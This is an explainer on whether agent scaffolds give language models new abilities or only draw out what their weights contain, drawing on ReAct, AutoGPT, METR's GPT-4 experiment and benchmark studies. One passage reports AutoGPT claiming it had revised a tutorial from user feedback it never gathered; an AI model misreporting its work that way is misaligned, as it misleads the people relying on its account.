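# Do agent scaffolds add new capability, or only expose what a model's weights already contain?

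## What a scaffold does to a language model

A scaffold, also called a harness or wrapper, is the software that turns a language model into an agent. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. The scaffold prepares the input, carries out actions specified in the output, such as running a program or searching the web, and passes the results back to the model as new input. The agent is the model and the scaffold running together. Examples of scaffolds include Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models. One model can run in many scaffolds, and it may do much better in one than in another. Researchers disagree about whether this means that a scaffold can give a model new abilities or only that it brings out abilities the model already had.

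### One call, and the loop around it

Training a language model fixes its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. In a single call, software splits the input text (the prompt) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and the software turns them back into text. The call does not change the weights, and the model retains nothing of the exchange afterwards. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software around it puts the earlier messages into every new prompt. The model's context window limits how much text fits. It is the largest number of tokens, counting both prompt and output, that the model can take into account in one call.

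A single call can therefore propose a repair to a program, but only from what the prompt and the weights contain. It cannot open another file or run the program to test the repair. A scaffold removes this restriction by calling the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex does this. The model's response is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, where a tool is any function the scaffold can run. If the response is a request, Codex runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool request.

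### Fixing a bug in five calls

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop's checkout test is failing and fix the problem. The scaffold has one tool, a shell, which runs commands on the programmer's computer and returns their output.

The first prompt contains general instructions, a description of the shell tool, the name of the current folder and the programmer's request. The model outputs a line of reasoning, roughly that it should start with the failure itself, and a request to run the tests. That request is only text, in a fixed format that gives the name of the tool and the command. The scaffold reads it and runs the command. One test fails because a basket worth 100 with a 10% discount should cost 90, but the shop's program calculates 81.

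For the second call, the scaffold sends the whole first prompt again, followed by the model's output and the test results. The model outputs a request to print the file that computes prices. The scaffold prints the file and appends its contents to the prompt, including two lines that each multiply the total by 0.9. On the third call, with both lines now in the prompt, the model outputs an edit that deletes one of them, and the scaffold makes the edit. On the fourth, the model outputs a request to run the tests again. The scaffold runs them, and they pass. On the fifth, the model outputs no tool request, only a message that the program was taking the discount twice. The scaffold shows the programmer this message and stops.

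Only the prompt changed between the five calls; the weights stayed the same. The scaffold passed the number 81 and the two faulty lines from the computer to the model, which inferred from 81 that the discount had been applied twice.

Real tasks are longer, and the prompt grows with every step. Bolin explains that each request Codex sends contains the whole conversation so far, so the total amount of data sent grows with the square of the number of steps. The servers can avoid most of the repeated computation when a new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, enough to fill the context window. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, a step called compaction. The model loses any detail left out of that list, unless the detail is saved in a file that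 the agent can open again.

### What scaffolds supply

The inventory differs from product to product. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared the results of 18 models under different scaffolds, give a long list of components, and most of it comes down to six:

- Tools let the agent run commands, edit files, search the web or call other software.
- Memory is storage outside the model, such as a file of notes, from which the scaffold can bring material back into a later prompt.
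- Context management settles what goes into each prompt, and what the scaffold shortens or leaves out.
- Planning prompts instruct the model to write out a plan and keep it up to date; Codex has a built-in tool for this.
- Several attempts with selection means running a task more than once and choosing among the results, for example by majority vote.
- Sub-agents are further model calls that each receive a part of the task and report back to a coordinating call.

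*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), adds to these a layer of checks and permissions: tests of the agent's work, limits on which files and networks it can reach, points at which a person must approve an action, and ways to undo mistakes. The survey represents an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model, or a set of models, and H is the scaffold.

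Small choices in H can matter. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent to fix software, it kept making mistakes with file names after it left the main folder, because the names it gave were still relative to that folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only full file paths, and the mistakes stopped, according to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*.

Scaffolds also differ in how much they leave to the model. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the steps and the model fills in each one, from agents in a narrower sense, in which the model's output determines what happens next. The checkout example is an agent in this sense. The distinction matters for judging where an ability comes from, because in a workflow the programmer does some of the planning.

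### From ReAct to teams of agents

The loop in the checkout example descends from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". *ReAct* treats a written thought as one more kind of action. If A is the set of actions available in an environment and L is the set of all pieces of text, the agent picks each step from the union A ∪ L. A step from A acts on the environment and brings back an observation. A step from L is a thought, and it only adds to the text that the model receives next. *ReAct* left the weights of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, unchanged and put a few worked examples in its prompt. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, this beat systems trained on thousands of examples or more by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively.

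Even in these first experiments, the loop helped less or not at all on other tasks, and its value also depended on the model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, the model answered 27.4% correctly using the loop with a simple Wikipedia search tool, and 29.4% when it reasoned step by step without a tool. Of the failed runs that Yao and colleagues inspected by hand, 47% failed because of reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions. When they prompted two smaller versions of PaLM, the loop gave the worst results of the four methods they tried, but it gave the best after they trained those models further on 3,000 successful runs.

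AutoGPT made the idea widely known in 2023, although it often got stuck. The AI safety educators BlueDot Impact describe it as a scaffolded version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that wrote its own next prompt instead of waiting for a person to do so. Coding agents followed, including Devin, Claude Code and Codex, which work across a whole collection of program files. Guo and colleagues divide this history by where engineers put their effort: first the wording of the prompt, then the information around it, then the whole scaffold, including its checks and error recovery, and lately the training of models to act as agents. All four kinds of work continue. By 2026 some scaffolds also ran several models as a team, with separate models for planning, coding and checking, and researchers had tried networks of up to a thousand agents.

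### How researchers measure agents

Much of the evidence about scaffolds comes from a few benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, changing the code so that a set of tests passes. GAIA's questions require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and each has one short answer that is easy to check.

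Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each comes with written instructions, an isolated computing environment, automatic tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists 20 of the tasks, which range from modernising a COBOL program, which the benchmark labels easy, to repairing the memory management of the programming language OCaml, which it labels hard. The benchmark's standard scaffold is a plain ReAct-style loop. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it solved 21 of the 36 tasks on which *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) first tested it. The Terminal-Bench team has since built a harder version, 3.0, on which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each passed about a third of their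 trials.

The time horizon is a different sort of measure. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays experts to do the tasks and times them, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time t. A standard way to write such a curve is

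p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon. It expresses how hard a task is, and an agent with a horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the best models in early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes. By November 2026, when METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the horizon was about a human working week, according to a news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But equal multiples on this scale are not equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found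 that 30-minute tasks were hardly harder for them than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Capability, performance and elicitation

Each of these scores measures the performance of an agent, meaning what a model in a particular scaffold did on a set of runs. The score is only evidence of capability, which is what a system can do under suitable conditions.

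An agent's results can differ from its ability through luck alone. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a task in that last group, a single failed run is weak evidence of what the agent can do. Faults in the test can also affect results. Merrill and Shaw (2025) recount that the first version of Terminal-Bench included a task about downloading a YouTube video, and because YouTube kept changing its defences against automated programs, a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Version 2.0 also had faults, and when Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of its 89 tasks, most of the agents it re-tested scored higher. Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1%,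 although neither the model nor the scaffold had gained an ability.

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can reach, through prompting, tools, scaffolds or light fine-tuning (a little extra training, which does change the weights). Before METR measures a time horizon, its staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and adjust the scaffold to remove failures they consider spurious. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it would reach with better elicitation. Nobody can observe this gap directly, but if someone later finds a better scaffold, the gap was at least as large as the improvement.

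To learn how a model will perform in practice, Gundlach and colleagues advise testing it in the scaffold people will use. To learn the most it can do, they advise trying several scaffolds and taking the best result.

The word "elicitation" suggests that a scaffold only draws out what is already in the model. Gundlach and colleagues define scaffolds as software meant "to improve AI operations or unlock new capabilities", which leaves the question open. When an agent repairs a program that the same model could not repair in a single call, the scaffold may have created the ability or drawn out one that training had put into the weights. The ability may also belong to the model and scaffold together, and to neither alone.

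The answer matters in practice because developers test models before release, and many proposed rules take effect when a model's training passes a certain amount of computation. Users can build new scaffolds around a model long afterwards, and BlueDot Impact points out that developers and policymakers find it hard to predict how. A thorough enough test before release could in principle find any ability the weights already contain, but testing or restricting the model alone may miss an ability that a later scaffold creates.

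## The view that wrapping a model creates abilities it lacked

On one view, the scaffold creates the ability. In the checkout example, the model could repair the shop's program only when it ran in a loop. Its weights stayed the same, so the loop must have added the missing ability. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) hold in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that many scaffolds enable a model to perform "an entirely novel task", such as synthesizing chemicals or playing Minecraft. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write in *AI Wellbeing* that language models by themselves "can't form memories or execute long-term plans", whereas an agent with a language model at its core can do both.

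### Action, memory and facts

On this view, a single model call cannot carry out an action, remember earlier calls or use facts from outside the prompt and the weights. According to *DeepThought* (2023), a design for self-motivated AI systems, models learn something from the text in their prompts, but this learning "vanishes when each conversation ends". A scaffold supplies the missing abilities, so the whole system can do things that no single call can, however good the model is.

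Tools can give a model facts that its weights do not contain. Suppose a computer holds a file with a password of 12 random digits. A model without access to the file can only guess, with a one in 10¹² chance of being right. A much larger model would guess no better, because the password appears nowhere in its training text. With a tool that lists and prints files, a modest model may find the password in a few steps. Davidson and colleagues describe a real test of this sort from 2023, in which researchers tried four agent designs. The agents could generally find a password on a computer, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet, so access to a computer did not enable them to do everything a person could do with one.

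Memory works in a similar way. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes a short program for each new action and saves it in a library. Later programs call earlier ones, so the agent builds complicated skills out of simple ones. Computer scientists have proved that certain models with unlimited outside memory can carry out any algorithm. Davidson and colleagues give a chemistry agent as an example of action. It combines several instances of GPT-4 with a liquid-handling robot. Asked to synthesize ibuprofen, it can search the web, work out a procedure, and write both code for the robot and instructions for human helpers.

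One objection is that a patient person could do the scaffold's job by hand, typing in each command the model suggests and pasting back the result. Seth Herd, in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion. In ordinary use, Herd writes, the person supplies the goal, judges the output and decides what to try next, so the person is already doing part of the thinking. On this account, the bare model never had the ability, and people credited it with work they were doing themselves.

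The reply does expose a gap in the password example, which shows that a model with a tool can do what the model alone cannot, but not that the tool added any skill. A person locked out of a library also learns less than a person inside it. A scaffold that brings in no new information is a harder case. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines why changes in guidance and control can improve a fixed model "without supplying new task facts or general-purpose tools". If such changes help a great deal, access cannot explain the improvement, and the loop must be changing how the parts of the model's work fit together.

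### Agency as a property of the loop

Herd, who spent about 20 years studying how the brain makes decisions, thinks that wrapping a model creates abilities it lacked. Herd compares a bare model to a person with excellent automatic language but no goal-directed agency or executive function. Executive function is psychologists' term for the ways a brain directs its own work, such as stopping to think, noticing that an approach has failed, or returning to the main task after a distraction.

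Herd uses AutoGPT as an example of how a script can supply abilities the model lacks. A user enters a goal, and a fixed prompt has the model break it into sub-goals. Each sub-goal leads to an action, such as a web search. The script then calls the model again to judge whether the sub-goal has been met, and either tries again or moves on. As a result, Herd writes, AutoGPT "pursues goals". A later definition, *Language model cognitive architecture* (2024), calls the model a "cognitive engine" and says the other components serve to make "the composite system goal-directed".

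Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach a similar position through the philosophy of mind. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and populated with agents running on GPT-3.5. The scaffold records everything each agent observes in a text file called its memory stream. It also has the model score these memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for each day. One agent's starting description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans.

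On one standard theory, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Over several simulated days, the agent meets this test for wanting to hold a party. A single call to GPT-3.5 does not last long enough to meet it. A sentence in the file is a desire and not, say, a memory because of how the scaffold uses it, or, in the words of *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), because of "the roles assigned to different stored sentences by the architecture". If a programmer replaced the sentence about the party with one about an election, the agent would pursue a different goal with the same weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find this reassuring. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* they argue that goals in plain text are easier to get right than goals that emerge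 from training.

An older argument in Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* supports the idea that being able to act makes an AI more capable. Branwen contrasts tool AIs, which only answer questions, with agent AIs, which also take actions. An agent can also just answer questions, so it can match a tool where actions don't help, and it can do better where they do, by choosing which data to collect, how long to compute and what to look up. Branwen's argument requires that the agent can learn when not to act, and early scaffolds did not always meet this condition. On HotpotQA, PaLM did slightly worse with *ReAct*'s loop and search tool than when it reasoned without them.

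But Branwen's essay also gives reasons to doubt the claim that agency lies in the loop. The agents in it learn to act through reinforcement learning, so training puts much of their skill at acting into the weights. Branwen also remarks on how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text. People with goals wrote that text, so a model may learn a good deal about pursuing goals before anyone builds a loop around it.

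Part of Herd's argument is also out of date. In 2023 Herd wrote that a model gets "one forward pass to make the decision", meaning one run through the network, and so cannot stop to predict the outcomes of its options. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length within a single call before they answer. A model still needs a scaffold, though perhaps only a simple one, to look something up or resume a task the next week.

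AutoGPT kept its goal in a file, but that was not enough to make it pursue the goal well. It often repeated itself or wandered off the task, which Herd compares to the behaviour of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex. Herd proposed improving the loop so that it would put the goal back into the prompt more often and ask the model whether its recent steps looked repetitive, though a better model might also have worked.

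### Measuring the gain in training compute

Davidson and colleagues made the first broad attempt to measure how much such additions improve a model. They reviewed published results for techniques applied after a model's initial training and sorted them into five kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives. Scaffolding enhancements, in the paper's narrower sense of the term, are programs that organise the model's reasoning and pass information between several copies of it. Solution choice means generating many answers and picking one. Data enhancements improve the material used for further training.

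A gain of five points on one benchmark may be harder to achieve than ten on another, so the scores need a common unit. Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have raised performance as much as the technique did. The calculation goes as follows. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, and measure its score with the technique. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need in order to reach that same score. The gain is

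CEG = C′ / C.

One of their conversions concerns verifiers for mathematics problems. A verifier here is a model that rates proposed solutions, so that the system can submit the best one. OpenAI researchers had compared verifiers trained on whether the final answer was right with verifiers trained on people's judgements of every step. The second kind scored about 8 percentage points higher. To turn the 8 points into compute, Davidson and colleagues looked at a larger model that had taken roughly 200 times as much compute to train. With verifiers of the first kind, the larger model scored 72% and the smaller one 52%, so a factor of 200 bought 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, then 8 points correspond to a factor of

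200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

Most of their estimates use a simpler method. When a small model with the technique outperforms a large model without it, the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's is a lower bound on the gain.

Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20-fold increase would. In the following examples from the survey, "extra training" is a share of the original training compute, and "running cost" compares the cost of an answer with and without the technique.

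| Technique | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | A calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Few-shot prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
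| Chain of thought | Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS | An agent loop that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Verification | A second model that rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data cleaning | Further training on carefully prepared scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

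Only some of these results come from scaffolding alone. Toolformer and data cleaning change the model's weights, and verification adds a second trained model. Toolformer also showed no significant improvement at translating, even though its tools included a translation system.

LATS is the clearest case of an agent scaffold around an unchanged model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train. They also tried to convert LATS's gain on HotpotQA into an equivalent increase in training compute, and got a factor of about 400. That figure rests on a line through two data points, and they call it very uncertain.

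### How far to trust the estimates

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they list the problems this caused. Researchers who invent a technique tend to publish the benchmarks on which it does best. The large models in a comparison may also have had too little training data for their size, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is and the technique more useful. The figure of over 9 for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, which had too little training data in this sense. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different family of models on eight other benchmarks, seven gave gains between 1.2 and 2, and the eighth gave no usable result. Some of the difference is due to the benchmarks, few of which involved mathematics. Still, the individual numbers are weak evidence. The broad finding, that additions requiring little compute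 can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute several times, is better supported.

The measure has a more serious problem with the agents that the argument from tools, memory and action is about. Finding C′ requires a bare model that reaches the same score. If no bare model can do the task at all, as with the random password or the chemistry robot, C′ does not exist and the measure cannot be used. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore give no figure for many of the scaffolds they review.

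The measure therefore gives no number where the claim of a new ability is strongest. Where it does give one, more training would have had the same effect as the scaffold, which fits either view. The gain of ten times the compute for GPT-3.5 in LATS could mean that the model gained an ability its weights lacked, or that the search brought out programming skill that a single attempt seldom showed.

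Later estimates have not removed the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the same measure to models trained to reason before answering, and estimated a gain of around 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the training and the longer thinking contributed about equal multiples. These gains came from changed weights and longer answers, not from scaffolds, but they are about as large as many in the 2023 survey.

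Gundlach and colleagues avoided the need for a bare-model baseline by comparing scaffolds with one another, as Davidson and colleagues had suggested. They measured money instead of training compute and found that, in some cases, a specialised scaffold matched a general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that this saving equals roughly two years of ordinary progress in reducing the cost of running models. Comparing scaffolds provides little evidence about what a model could do without one.

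### What should happen if the view is right

If scaffolds create abilities, a model with fixed weights should keep scoring higher as people build better scaffolds, without reaching a ceiling set by those weights. This should hold even on tasks where the new scaffold adds no facts or tools. Developers who test a model thoroughly before release should still be surprised, years later, by what it can do in a new scaffold.

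On this view, weak models should benefit too, since the loop supplies what they are missing, but the early evidence is unfavourable. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gained more than smaller ones, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools at all.

The claim about agency can be tested more directly. If it is true, a system should drift from its goal without the parts of the loop that store the goal, bring it back and check progress. If a model can instead stay on course through a long task with little more than a shell and a plain loop, then most of what Herd attributed to the script is in the weights.

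Finally, scaffolds should still matter as models improve. Gundlach and colleagues expect them to remain important or become more so, but *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* raises the possibility that stronger models increasingly work out the procedures that developers used to write for them. In 2023, when AutoGPT was new, Herd already thought it "quite possible" that the continued development of large models would eclipse the whole approach.

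## The view that scaffolds only draw out what training put in

The opposing view is that an agent's skill comes from its model's weights, and a scaffold only gives the model a chance to use it. Supporters of this view can accept that a model needs a tool to read a file it has never seen. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, grants this point in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, saying that if a model without web access doesn't know when someone was born, thinking for longer won't help. But supporters deny that the loop adds any skill at choosing what to look up or working out what it means. In the checkout example, they would credit the diagnosis to the model.

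### Changing one part at a time

The main argument for this view is that an agent fails when researchers put a weaker model in the same scaffold's loop, but keeps much of its performance when they simplify the loop and leave the model unchanged.

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested four models in the same AutoGPT loop, using 134 ALFWorld games and 50 WebShop instructions. Each model received the goal, a description of the tools and a few examples of their use.

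| Model in the AutoGPT loop | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.5% | 24% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 8.2% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.5% | 12% |
| Vicuna, an open model | 0% | 0% |

Vicuna could not start the WebShop tasks because it could not produce output in the format the loop required. Claude and GPT-3.5 had trouble with steps that the instructions left unstated, such as how to heat a mug. Small models trained by imitation for these two tests reached 30.6% and 22.7%, so the loop was worth using only with GPT-4, and barely so on WebShop.

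Yang and colleagues then added an action suggested by the small trained model to the prompt at each step. On ALFWorld, this raised GPT-4's success rate slightly, to 51.5%, but cut GPT-3.5's to 3%. On WebShop, it helped every model they tested, and with five suggestions per step GPT-3.5 reached 23%, almost level with GPT-4 on its own. This doesn't clearly show that the scaffold added capability, because the useful suggestions came from another trained model. When GPT-3.5 received random suggestions instead, its success rate fell to 6%.

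Later models show the same dependence. Guo and colleagues report that SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Opus 4.

The best-known case for the other half of the argument is mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose core is about 100 lines of code. It gives the model a shell and a plain ReAct loop, and SWE-bench uses it to compare models on equal terms. With Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8%, while OpenHands, a much larger framework, scored 77.6%. The comparison is rough because Guo and colleagues pool results for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for scientific work, found that a minimal scaffold beat both Hermes Agent (64.6%) and Claude Code (62.2%) with the same model, and that scores dropped sharply in every scaffold with a weaker model. METR (2026) likewise found no advantage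 for Claude Code or Codex over its own simple scaffolds.

Swapping one model for another also weakens the argument that scaffolds create memory. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two Claude models that played Pokémon with a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had only reached the second town and had filled 31 files, two of which held nearly the same notes on caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had 10 organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures. Both models could save notes, but only Opus 4.6 wrote many that were useful to reread.

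Substitution does not show that the loop itself contributes nothing, because even a "simplified" scaffold has a loop, a shell and a record of what has happened so far, and without these the agent fails whatever its model. Brown says that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, did not get very far in Pokémon without a scaffold. The size of each effect also depends on how different the substitutes are. Vicuna is a much weaker model than GPT-4, whereas most of the scaffolds in these comparisons share the same basic loop. Among 18 models that were all near the frontier when released, Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 23.2% of problems with SWE-agent but 38.8% with Agentless, a scaffold that fixes the order of the steps in advance. Substitution therefore shows that agents need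 a good model but often don't need elaborate scaffolding.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The first popular agents included AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small software company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*. At about the same time, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima tried to build a company that GPT-4 would run by itself, and produced BabyAGI, a simpler program that works through a list of tasks. Enthusiasts expected such agents to plan and carry out a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or to run a marketing business. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that language models were "quite limited" but agents built on them were "potentially much more powerful".

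A reviewer who tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI that April could not find one practical use for either. Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* describes asking AutoGPT for a three-page website with a privacy policy stating that the company collected no user data. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, the policy said that the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. On another task, AutoGPT proposed testing a Windows tutorial on a group of users. About ten seconds later it reported that it had revised the tutorial based on their feedback, although it had no way to reach any users. When asked for five tutorials, BabyAGI wrote the first, then replaced the whole list and started again at number one, repeatedly, until the reviewer stopped it.

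The loop caused some of these failures. For example, AutoGPT could not ask the user a follow-up question. But the made-up feedback and the bad plans came from the model, and the reviewer predicted that the agents would improve when the models did.

Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) recounts that users had largely abandoned both programs by the end of 2023. GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list of tasks and sometimes complete a few, but small early mistakes led to larger ones. Agents that could reliably finish long assignments began to appear in the second half of 2024. One was Bolt.new, which builds an app from a single request. Its maker, StackBlitz, had tried to build a similar product early in 2024 but gave up because the models' code was not accurate enough. It succeeded on a second attempt after better models arrived in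 the middle of the year.

Scaffolds also changed in those years, so this history is not a controlled experiment. AutoGPT made the model write out thoughts, reasoning, a plan and a criticism at every step, and it had a separate database for memory. Mini-SWE-agent has none of this, yet with a 2025 model it does work that AutoGPT could not. This shift to a simpler design makes it harder for an advocate of scaffolds to argue that AutoGPT was badly designed and that later designs fixed it.

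### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that used the same tasks to measure the gains from improving the weights and from improving the scaffold. The versions of GPT-4 it used are long out of date, but few later studies separate the two effects as clearly.

METR put together 195 tasks in 12 families. Some involved computer work: programming puzzles, building a small web server, repairing faulty servers, or cloning a simple game. Others were questions, including 49 from GAIA, 50 from a hard science test called GPQA, and 38 that asked for rough numerical estimates. Each run had a budget of 500,000 tokens, enough for the agents' performance to level off. METR built four scaffolds of rising complexity:

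- *Basic* had a short prompt and two tools, for running shell commands and Python programs.
- *Chat* used OpenAI's own message format and its built-in method for calling tools.
- *All tools* added web browsing, file editing, vision and aids to structured reasoning, and handled errors better.
- *All tools + RM* generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a version of the same model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

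METR tested GPT-4 before post-training, the March 2023 release, and the June 2023 release, all in the basic scaffold. The base model had learned only to continue text, so METR put an example of an agent at work in its prompt. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably came from a different base model, so a difference in score might have had nothing to do with post-training.

In the same scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% (±2 points) of the tasks and the June release on 30% (±6), a sixfold increase from OpenAI's post-training. METR then tested the June release in more complex scaffolds, and the most complex reached 38% (±6). The 8-point rise was not statistically significant, and part of it may have come from training, since the last version of the scaffold used a trained reward model. With the same model, a version of AutoGPT and a standard implementation of ReAct both did noticeably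 worse than the basic scaffold.

Post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most complex scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve a model that has already been competently trained as an agent.

METR lists several reasons for caution. Its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and a better prompt would probably have raised the 5% and narrowed the gap. METR had also kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could do at least one of the tasks, which may exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength. However, METR tried a limited and somewhat idiosyncratic set of techniques and could train the model only through OpenAI's public service, so it expected that substantial improvements remained to be found. Question answering and reasoning also made up about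 60% of the final score's weight, and a scaffold may matter less for those tasks than for long practical projects.

### Why post-training counts as training

Researchers often put post-training and scaffolds in the same category. Davidson and colleagues call both "post-training enhancements", and describe fine-tuning as a way to elicit particular skills. A reader could therefore take METR's result to show how much a developer can add to a finished model.

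Grouping post-training with scaffolding makes sense for estimating costs, since both cost little compared with the original training run, but it obscures whether an ability is in the weights or in the scaffold. Post-training changes the weights, so its benefit goes with the model into every scaffold, while a scaffold's benefit disappears when someone removes the scaffold. Anyone who ran the June release in their own loop got the benefit of its post-training without knowing how OpenAI had produced it.

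METR's experiment can't settle whether post-training taught GPT-4 to act or merely made it use skills it had picked up from predicting text, because little work went into drawing out the base model's abilities. If a good enough prompt could have taken the base model to 30%, the skill was there before post-training; otherwise, post-training added it. This view requires only that the skill was in the weights of the June release, which is true in either case.

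### The bitter lesson

An argument from the history of AI suggests that what models learn in training will continue to matter more than hand-built scaffolds. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds progress back. As computation gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it outperform the hand-built ones. In one of his examples, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

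Many engineers now see scaffolds as the same mistake, because a script that makes a model plan, act and then criticise itself builds in its author's theory of how to solve problems. Raykar (2025) grants that weaker models needed some of these tricks, but thinks that forcing a capable model through complex workflows and roles may amount to "fighting against the model weights". Raykar would instead give the agent an environment that returns useful feedback and let it work out its own approach. Brown goes further and says that "the ideal harness is no harness". Brown recalls that before OpenAI had reasoning models, engineers built complicated systems that called GPT-4o many times to approximate reasoning. Reasoning models then did better when given only the question, and adding such systems often made them worse.

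Training can put such procedures into the weights without anyone writing them out. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes how models trained on problems with checkable answers learned on their own to break a problem into steps and to go back when an approach failed. Anthropic found something similar with Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish work too early as its context window filled, a flaw Anthropic calls context anxiety. Engineers made the scaffold clear the window and start afresh. Opus 4.5 did not have the problem, so the resets became "dead weight".

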